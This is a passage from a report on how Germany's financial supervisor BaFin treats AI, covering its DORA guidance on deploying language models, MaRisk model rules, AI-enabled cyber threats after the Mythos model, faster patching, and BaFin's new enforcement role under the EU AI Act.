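| On the firm's own premises | They stay in the firm's own infrastructure | Too few skilled staff, attacks on badly maintained software, limited computing capacity | Strict access control, continuous updates, hardware planned for expected demand |
| In the cloud, inside the firm's tenant | They are in the cloud but stay in the tenant | Dependence on the model's operator unless the model is open source, capacity that cannot always grow | Several models from different providers, early capacity planning |
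| In the cloud, outside the firm's tenant | They leave the tenant and reach the model's provider | Loss of control over confidential data | Contract terms, a filter for confidential inputs, limits on uploads, access only to less sensitive data |

BaFin did not recommend any of the three options, and its comparison left out their costs. The first gives the firm full control but leaves it with all the risks of development and maintenance. BaFin's assistant, RAGulator, comes closest to this option because it runs in BaFin's own data centres.

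In the second set-up, using several models helps less if their developers depend on the same cloud company or chipmaker, the kind of link Speer had described two weeks earlier. Using several models also requires more maintenance.

The third set-up typically arises when a firm's own software calls a cloud provider's LLM, or when standard office software includes an assistant. BaFin noted that users may not know they are calling an AI model. An employee who asks a word processor to shorten a letter about a customer's debts may unknowingly send those details to the model's provider. A small bank could easily end up with this set-up without deciding to introduce an LLM.

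### Do the existing rules suffice?

BaFin concluded that DORA's requirements are sufficient for an effective framework to manage the ICT risks of AI systems. This conclusion doesn't extend to all the risks of AI. DORA protects data against unauthorised changes, but BaFin conceded that DORA has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as completeness, accuracy or representativeness. A lender's training data could therefore be secure but include very few single women.

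The guidance also leaves a gap on hallucinations. BaFin mentioned them in the case study only as one of the challenges that are "not directly ICT-relevant", although convincing falsehoods had been its main concern about generative AI in January 2024. The classification makes sense if ICT risk means outages, attacks and data loss, because an LLM can state a falsehood while every server is working normally. It is less consistent with BaFin's chapter on testing. DORA's tests have to establish whether a system is suitable for its intended purpose, and an insurer's chatbot meant to tell customers what their policies cover is not suitable if it often gets this wrong. These tests may therefore identify some unreliable chatbots before launch, but BaFin did not specify a tolerable error rate.

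Banks would look first to MaRisk, the risk-management circular, for rules on accuracy. According to PwC Deutschland, MaRisk's 2023 module on models closed a regulatory gap because it was the first German supervisory text to cover models based on machine learning and AI. The consultancy 1 PLUS i (2024) interpreted the requirement of sufficient explainability to mean that a bank must be able to follow how inputs affect outputs, and should check this during validation. BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), the revised circular of 30 June 2026, still has a section on the use of models, now numbered AT 4.3.4.

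It remains doubtful whether a drafting assistant is a "model" in this sense. The consultation draft for the 2023 module had tied the term to quantitative estimates. According to the German banking associations' response, Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Stellungnahme BaFin-Konsultation 02/2026 9. MaRisk-Novelle* (2026), the examples in the 2026 draft also suggest a quantitative meaning: methods for classifying and measuring risks, and stress tests.

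The associations also asked BaFin to clarify that "regular" model reviews means reviews at least every three years and whenever there is a specific reason. Their passage on models does not mention AI. Three years may be reasonable for a stable statistical model, but a rented LLM could change many times in that period. If an update is unannounced, the bank has no obvious reason to test the model again.

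Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026) reports that the new version of MaRisk also no longer covers the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly. PwC Deutschland described the ECB's own guide to internal models as setting standards for model risk at these banks. But internal models are the ones that banks use to calculate required capital, which do not include chatbots.

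The MaRisk circular for banks does not apply to insurers. Besides DORA, they have to consider data protection law and the AI Act, whose duties depend on how a firm uses AI. *DORA, DS-GVO und KI-VO als einheitlicher Compliance-Rahmen für Versicherungsunternehmen* (2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, notes that the three laws have different aims but often apply to the same processes, data and providers, for instance when AI assesses risks or handles claims. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about sewer damage, the remaining rules are mostly the general duty of proper business organisation and the insurer's possible liability to the customer, neither of which specifies how accurate the chatbot has to be.

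PwC's *Jedes Modell zählt* reports that some institutions put AI under the same controls as their other models, while others control it separately. Both groups struggle with the opacity of general-purpose models from outside providers.

VÖB was less confident than BaFin in the existing rules. It accepted that the rules on model risk, internal controls and responsibility apply in principle, but said they do not always transfer easily to learning, adaptive systems. It suggested clearer minimum guardrails for traceability, validation, documentation and controls, without additional detailed regulation. BaFin's guidance covers documentation, traceability and controls for ICT risk, but not the validation of the model itself.

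VÖB also asked how AI fits the rule that two people must check certain work. Some banks already use AI as the "first pair of eyes" in analysis or coding. BaFin had partly answered this in 2021, when it accepted an algorithm in place of one of two employees in sanctions screening. It did so because the remaining employee still checked every case independently, which an employee who only reads through an LLM's analysis does not do.

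### How much weight the guidance carries

Unlike BaFin's usual guidance, this document "defines no supervisory expectations", a disclaimer BaFin repeated in the case study. BaFin called the text optional help and said it was not a binding interpretation of DORA.

That is surprising, because BaFin had promised in January 2025 to communicate "updated expectations" once it had analysed how firms were using AI. BaFin seems to have done at least part of that analysis, since the guidance draws on conversations with firms, but BaFin says the text does not contain the expectations. It may have planned to publish them separately, or it may have decided that firmer language would be premature for a technology that changes so quickly. BaFin described the guidance as a living document that it could adapt.

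Many advisers nevertheless read it as a set of demands. PayTechLaw's legal blog post *AI in the financial sector* notes the disclaimer but then says that BaFin "requires" a structured development process from planning to operation. BaFin wrote only that robust project management covering these phases "helps". Banking.vision's *AI governance and risk management* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that institutions should generally develop an AI strategy, whereas BaFin had observed that they often do. Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* (2026) refers to "algorithms in a regulatory straitjacket". These firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in making the guidance sound strict.

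The law firm Jones Day was more careful in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026). It called the guidance non-binding but predicted that supervisors would use it as a "de-facto benchmark". This is plausible, because an inspector who has to judge a bank's LLM will probably consult the only detailed text BaFin has written on the subject. However, Jones Day cited no inspection in which this had happened.

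Separating the law in the guidance from the advice resolves much of the disagreement. Where BaFin wrote that firms "must" do something and cited an article, the duty usually comes from DORA and would exist without the guidance, as with the yearly test of continuity plans. Where it wrote that a measure is "sensible" or "has proved useful", a firm may choose another one. A bank without an AI strategy therefore breaks no rule that BaFin cited, but it needs another way to show an inspector that its management has the risks under control. No banking or insurance association is yet known to have commented on the guidance itself.

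## New cyber threats and new powers under the AI Act, 2026

In its December 2025 guidance, BaFin treated AI mainly as a system that firms install and have to look after. During 2026 it paid more attention to attackers' use of AI and to AI's effects on customers. It published *Risks in BaFin's Focus 2026* on 28 January. By May, a new model from the American developer Anthropic had changed BaFin's view of the cyber threat. At the end of July, BaFin became one of the authorities enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany.

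### AI in the 2026 risk report

BaFin named six risks to the financial markets and, for the first time, three to consumers, but AI is not among them. According to a law firm's summary, Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks in BaFin’s Focus 2026* (2026), BaFin again discussed firms' use of AI under digitalisation, one of its longer-term trends. It saw both opportunities and risks and said it would keep monitoring them.

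AI matters more in two of the six market risks. One is the threat of serious cyber incidents, which BaFin attributed partly to geopolitical tensions and partly to the growing use of complex IT systems and AI. *BaFin publishes its 2026 Risks in Focus* (Huertas, 2026) also mentions new methods of attack that AI makes possible. The other is dependence on a few technology providers, most of them outside Germany. Recent outages disrupted several sectors at once.

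BaFin had new ways to study this dependence. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers, and BaFin planned to analyse the registers across the whole sector. If firms correctly record the companies behind their AI tools, BaFin could count how many banks rely on the same language model, a figure it did not publish in 2025. The European supervisory authorities had also designated certain providers as critical, and BaFin now contributes to the joint teams that examine them. This partly meets the request of VÖB, the public banks' association, for central examinations, but BaFin still holds each firm fully responsible for its own providers.

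According to Huertas, BaFin expected in January that the risk from dependence on providers would rise and that the threat of serious cyber incidents would stay at its high level. It gave up the second forecast within four months.

BaFin's doubts about AI shares concern a separate risk, a sharp fall in financial markets. According to *BaFin risk report* (2026) by SAFE, a Frankfurt research institute, BaFin wrote that it was unclear whether the facts would justify the "growth and price euphoria" around AI. TradeInformer's *BaFin highlights crypto influencers and ‘buy-now -pay-later’* reports that Branson named disappointing AI performance, trade conflicts and high government debt as possible causes of a sudden correction.

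A firm can be exposed to this risk without using any AI. Suppose a life insurer does all its work in spreadsheets but has money in a global share fund. If technology companies make up a quarter of the fund and their shares fall by 40% while all other shares hold steady, the fund loses 10% of its value. BaFin's response to this risk also differs because it looks at firms' investments rather than their software. It planned to identify firms with large and risky market exposures and to study the links between banks and lenders outside the banking system.

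To some extent, one risk falls as the other rises, because AI that disappoints investors would probably be less useful to attackers too. Both could still harm a bank at the same time if it rented its model from an AI company that falling share prices had left short of money. Speer had warned of such financial ties in December 2025. But BaFin saw "no reason for alarmism", because most banks and insurers were profitable and well capitalised.

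### Mythos and the warning of 12 May

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed banks and their supervisors. A BaFin spokesperson told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that other developers would probably release similar models. Banks should expect new vulnerabilities to be found soon and be ready to fix them quickly, according to osna.fm's *German Regulators Warn Banks About Cyber Risks Posed by Advanced AI Models*.

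BaFin was more forceful on 12 May, when it called cyber risks "growing" and "substantial". *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (Sims, Reuters) quotes Branson as saying that the new models find many vulnerabilities in old and new IT systems with "remarkable speed" and will exploit them ever faster. *BaFin warns of increasing cyber risks as it increases tech inspections* (FStech) quotes him as saying that firms therefore had to patch them "far more quickly".

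In January 2025 Branson had been concerned about phishing messages and malicious code. Phishing depends on a person making a mistake, so training and a second login step help against it. Neither helps much if an attacker finds a hole in a bank server connected to the internet, because no employee has to click on anything. The damage could also be wider, because a single flaw in a popular program can let an attacker into every firm that uses it, without having to fool each victim separately. The malicious code of 2025 was closer to the new threat, but criminals still had to find a weakness to use it on, and models like Mythos speed up that search.

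### Why less time is a problem for banks

When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker writes a patch and sends it to customers. A bank usually tests the patch on a copy of its system, prepares a way to undo it, and waits for a quiet night or weekend to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack firms that have not updated.

Suppose a bank takes 20 days to install a patch, and attackers take 30 days to turn the same patch into a working attack. The bank finishes with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is exposed for 18 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. If attackers find the flaw before the software's maker does, no patch exists yet and the bank has to rely on its other defences.

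At a webinar on 24 June, Speer said that firms must prepare to assess and close a large number of new vulnerabilities in a short time, according to the Bankenverband's fact sheet (2026). If 200 patches arrive in a month and a team can test only 40, for example, it has to choose which to test first. BaFin advised starting with critical systems. To do that, a bank needs to know which systems it has, which of them are reachable from the internet and which programs run on them.

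Speer also called for solutions for outdated, "unpatchable" systems. An old program may no longer receive patches because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. The bank can then restrict access to the program or separate it from the rest of the network until it finds a replacement. This is difficult if the program manages customers' accounts, because the banking app, cash machines and payment systems all need to exchange data with it.

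A bank that shortens its tests to patch faster may cause an outage. Huertas notes that IT incidents often result from changes and updates, and CrowdStrike's faulty update caused one in July 2024. DORA's detailed rules require firms to set deadlines for installing patches but let each firm choose how long they are, so each has to decide how much testing it can give up. Neither Sims nor FStech reports that BaFin proposed a specific number of days.

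The webinar's advice contains a similar tension. Because attackers increasingly plant harmful code in software components from outside suppliers, the Bankenverband recommends that firms specify the exact version of each component rather than automatically take the latest. This protects firms from malicious updates, but somebody has to notice when the chosen version turns out to have a vulnerability and change it by hand. The fact sheet suggests a dedicated vulnerability manager for smaller banks to follow up such cases, along with more automation.

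Banks can use the same kind of AI to search their own software for weaknesses, and the Bankenverband recommends that they do. But in May, Sims reported that some American banks had access to Mythos while banks elsewhere were still trying to get it. Speer pointed out that the conditions of access could change daily, which adds to the dependence on foreign providers that BaFin had already warned about.

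Sims and FStech mention no case of someone using such a model to attack a German bank. BaFin based its warning on what the models can do. Expecting a supervisor to wait for the first successful attack would be unreasonable, since replacing an old account system takes years.

### Shorter inspections

On 12 May BaFin also announced a new division for targeted inspections, which it calls "IT spotlights". Branson said they take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin can carry out more of them and respond sooner to new incidents. A spotlight might, for instance, cover only how quickly a bank fixed one particular vulnerability. However, inspectors may miss a serious weakness outside the area they are inspecting. Neither press report gives the number of spotlights BaFin plans.

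Two weeks later BaFin announced that it was moving staff to areas where risks were rising. According to A&O Shearman's *Bafin strengthens anti-financial crime and cyber supervision* (2026), about 30 new posts were for supervising money-laundering controls. Cyber supervision was also to receive more resources, but the law firm gives no figure. Branson expected firms to spend more as well. He said they could afford better cybersecurity and called it "an urgent and essential investment".

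In a letter of 7 July, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) was more specific, telling the large banks it supervises directly to submit an action plan by 31 October that covers, among other things, replacing outdated technology. The European supervisory authorities are working with national authorities such as BaFin to clarify what they expect of financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

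BaFin's position on the existing rules shifted slightly. In December it concluded that DORA was sufficient for managing the ICT risks of firms' own AI systems. In June Speer still called full implementation of DORA and good basic security a solid foundation, but said further steps were necessary. He named practical steps and did not ask for a new law.

### BaFin's role under the AI Act

Germany's law implementing the AI Act came into force on 29 July 2026 and made BaFin the market surveillance authority for AI systems directly linked to regulated financial activities. Market surveillance comes from product safety law, under which authorities check whether goods on sale meet the rules. In *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* (Fiedler, 2026), Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's department for cyber risks and technology, stressed that market surveillance differs from ordinary financial supervision.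 He said BaFin will not check every AI system in every firm.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, oversees a bank's other AI systems, such as those for personnel management. In March, Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft (2026) had called this split inefficient and a burden on banks and authorities, because banks usually manage their risks as a whole. A bank that uses one LLM for loan applications and job applications would have to deal with two authorities. But the split also lets one authority apply the same standard to hiring software at a bank and at a carmaker.

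Reuters' *Germany’s financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* (2026) reports that BaFin can order fines under the new law. The AI Act limits fines to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including failure to disclose a chatbot. The higher of the two amounts applies to large firms and the lower to small ones. An insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice and €60 million for an undisclosed chatbot.

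### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but Germany had not yet tasked BaFin with enforcing them in the financial sector. According to Reuters, one ban covers collecting and analysing sensitive information that could unfairly disadvantage the people concerned. An invented example is an insurer that scores customers on their private social contacts, which have nothing to do with the insured risk, and refuses cover to those with low scores. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic hardship to push them into harmful decisions.

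Transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A bank can be the provider if it builds a chatbot on a rented model and offers it under its own name.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. In finance these are mainly systems that assess the creditworthiness of private individuals or that assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026) by the security consultancy usd.

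Providers of high-risk systems will have to use sufficiently representative training data, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. The first two duties cover data quality and output accuracy, which BaFin's DORA guidance left out, but they apply to only a small part of what banks and insurers do with AI. Home insurance, loans to companies and fraud detection are outside the high-risk category. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly.

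According to usd, firms also need to determine when an older statistical method becomes an AI system. The answer matters greatly in lending, where BaFin found in 2023 that banks typically relied on logistic regression.

### Language models that only staff use

For an LLM that customers never see, the purpose decides which duties apply. The table shows how the Act treats some typical uses.

| Use of the LLM | Main duty under the AI Act | Start | Authority |
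| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering customers' questions about their insurance | Disclosure that it is AI | 2 August 2026 | BaFin |
| Rating private loan applicants, even if only staff see the rating | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | BaFin |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Drafting internal emails | No high-risk duties, and disclosure is unnecessary where the use of AI is obvious | – | – |

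Whether an LLM is used for a high-risk purpose under the Act depends on the task, so the same employee can use it for both high-risk and other purposes. A loan officer who asks an LLM to polish a letter is not using it for a high-risk purpose. If she asks it to sort an applicant's documents, the Act's exception for narrow or preparatory tasks may apply. If she asks it how likely the applicant is to repay, the LLM is assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use even though she makes the final decision. A bank that sets up a general-purpose LLM for such ratings can also take on the duties of a provider, including those on training data, which are hard to meet if it rents the model from another company.

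DORA still covers the email assistant, as BaFin explained in its December guidance. The AI Act as passed in 2024 also required firms to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Fiedler reports that BaFin expects firms to keep building this knowledge.

### Innovation and enforcement since July

Branson presented the new powers as protection for customers. He told Reuters that BaFin would ensure fair access to financial services and make sure that "no one is discriminated against as a result of AI". According to usd, he also insisted that people must be able to intervene in decisions and reverse them. BaFin staff had already raised concerns about discrimination in August 2024, but BaFin can now also rely on a law written for AI.

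Obermöller said the AI Act only sets guardrails and leaves "plenty of room for innovation". Julia Wiens, BaFin's head of insurance supervision, had summed up the approach for insurers in May as "Move fast – but stay compliant!" Firms will be able to try out new applications in regulatory sandboxes, where they develop a system under an authority's guidance, and in tests under real conditions. Since 2023 BaFin has also discussed AI at a round table with the industry, the Bundesbank, the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security.

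The two aims are compatible as long as the safeguards don't require an insurer to give up much. They conflict when an insurer's new model predicts illness more accurately than its old one but the insurer cannot explain the prices the new model sets. Wiens named limited explainability, unsuitable training data and wrong results as risks that insurers must deal with systematically. Fiedler's account does not cover how much accuracy an insurer should give up for a model it can explain.

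usd reports that BaFin intends to link its market surveillance closely to its regular supervision. Firms can therefore build on their existing DORA controls, and an inspector who finds a problem with a credit model may have to consider it under both banking law and the AI Act.

Some firms seem unprepared for BaFin's requirements. In October, IT Finanzmagazin's *BaFin prüft Banken-KI* (2026) described many companies as lacking a solid basis and a suitable strategy for meeting them. It advises banks in its headline not to launch AI without an inventory of systems, a risk class and an audit trail (a record of what the system did). This is trade-press advice, not an inspection finding. By early December 2026, no BaFin fine under the AI Act was publicly known. That is weak evidence of how firms are behaving, because BaFin had been able to impose such fines for only four months, supervisors keep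 most inspection findings confidential, and the duties for credit and insurance models would not apply for another year.
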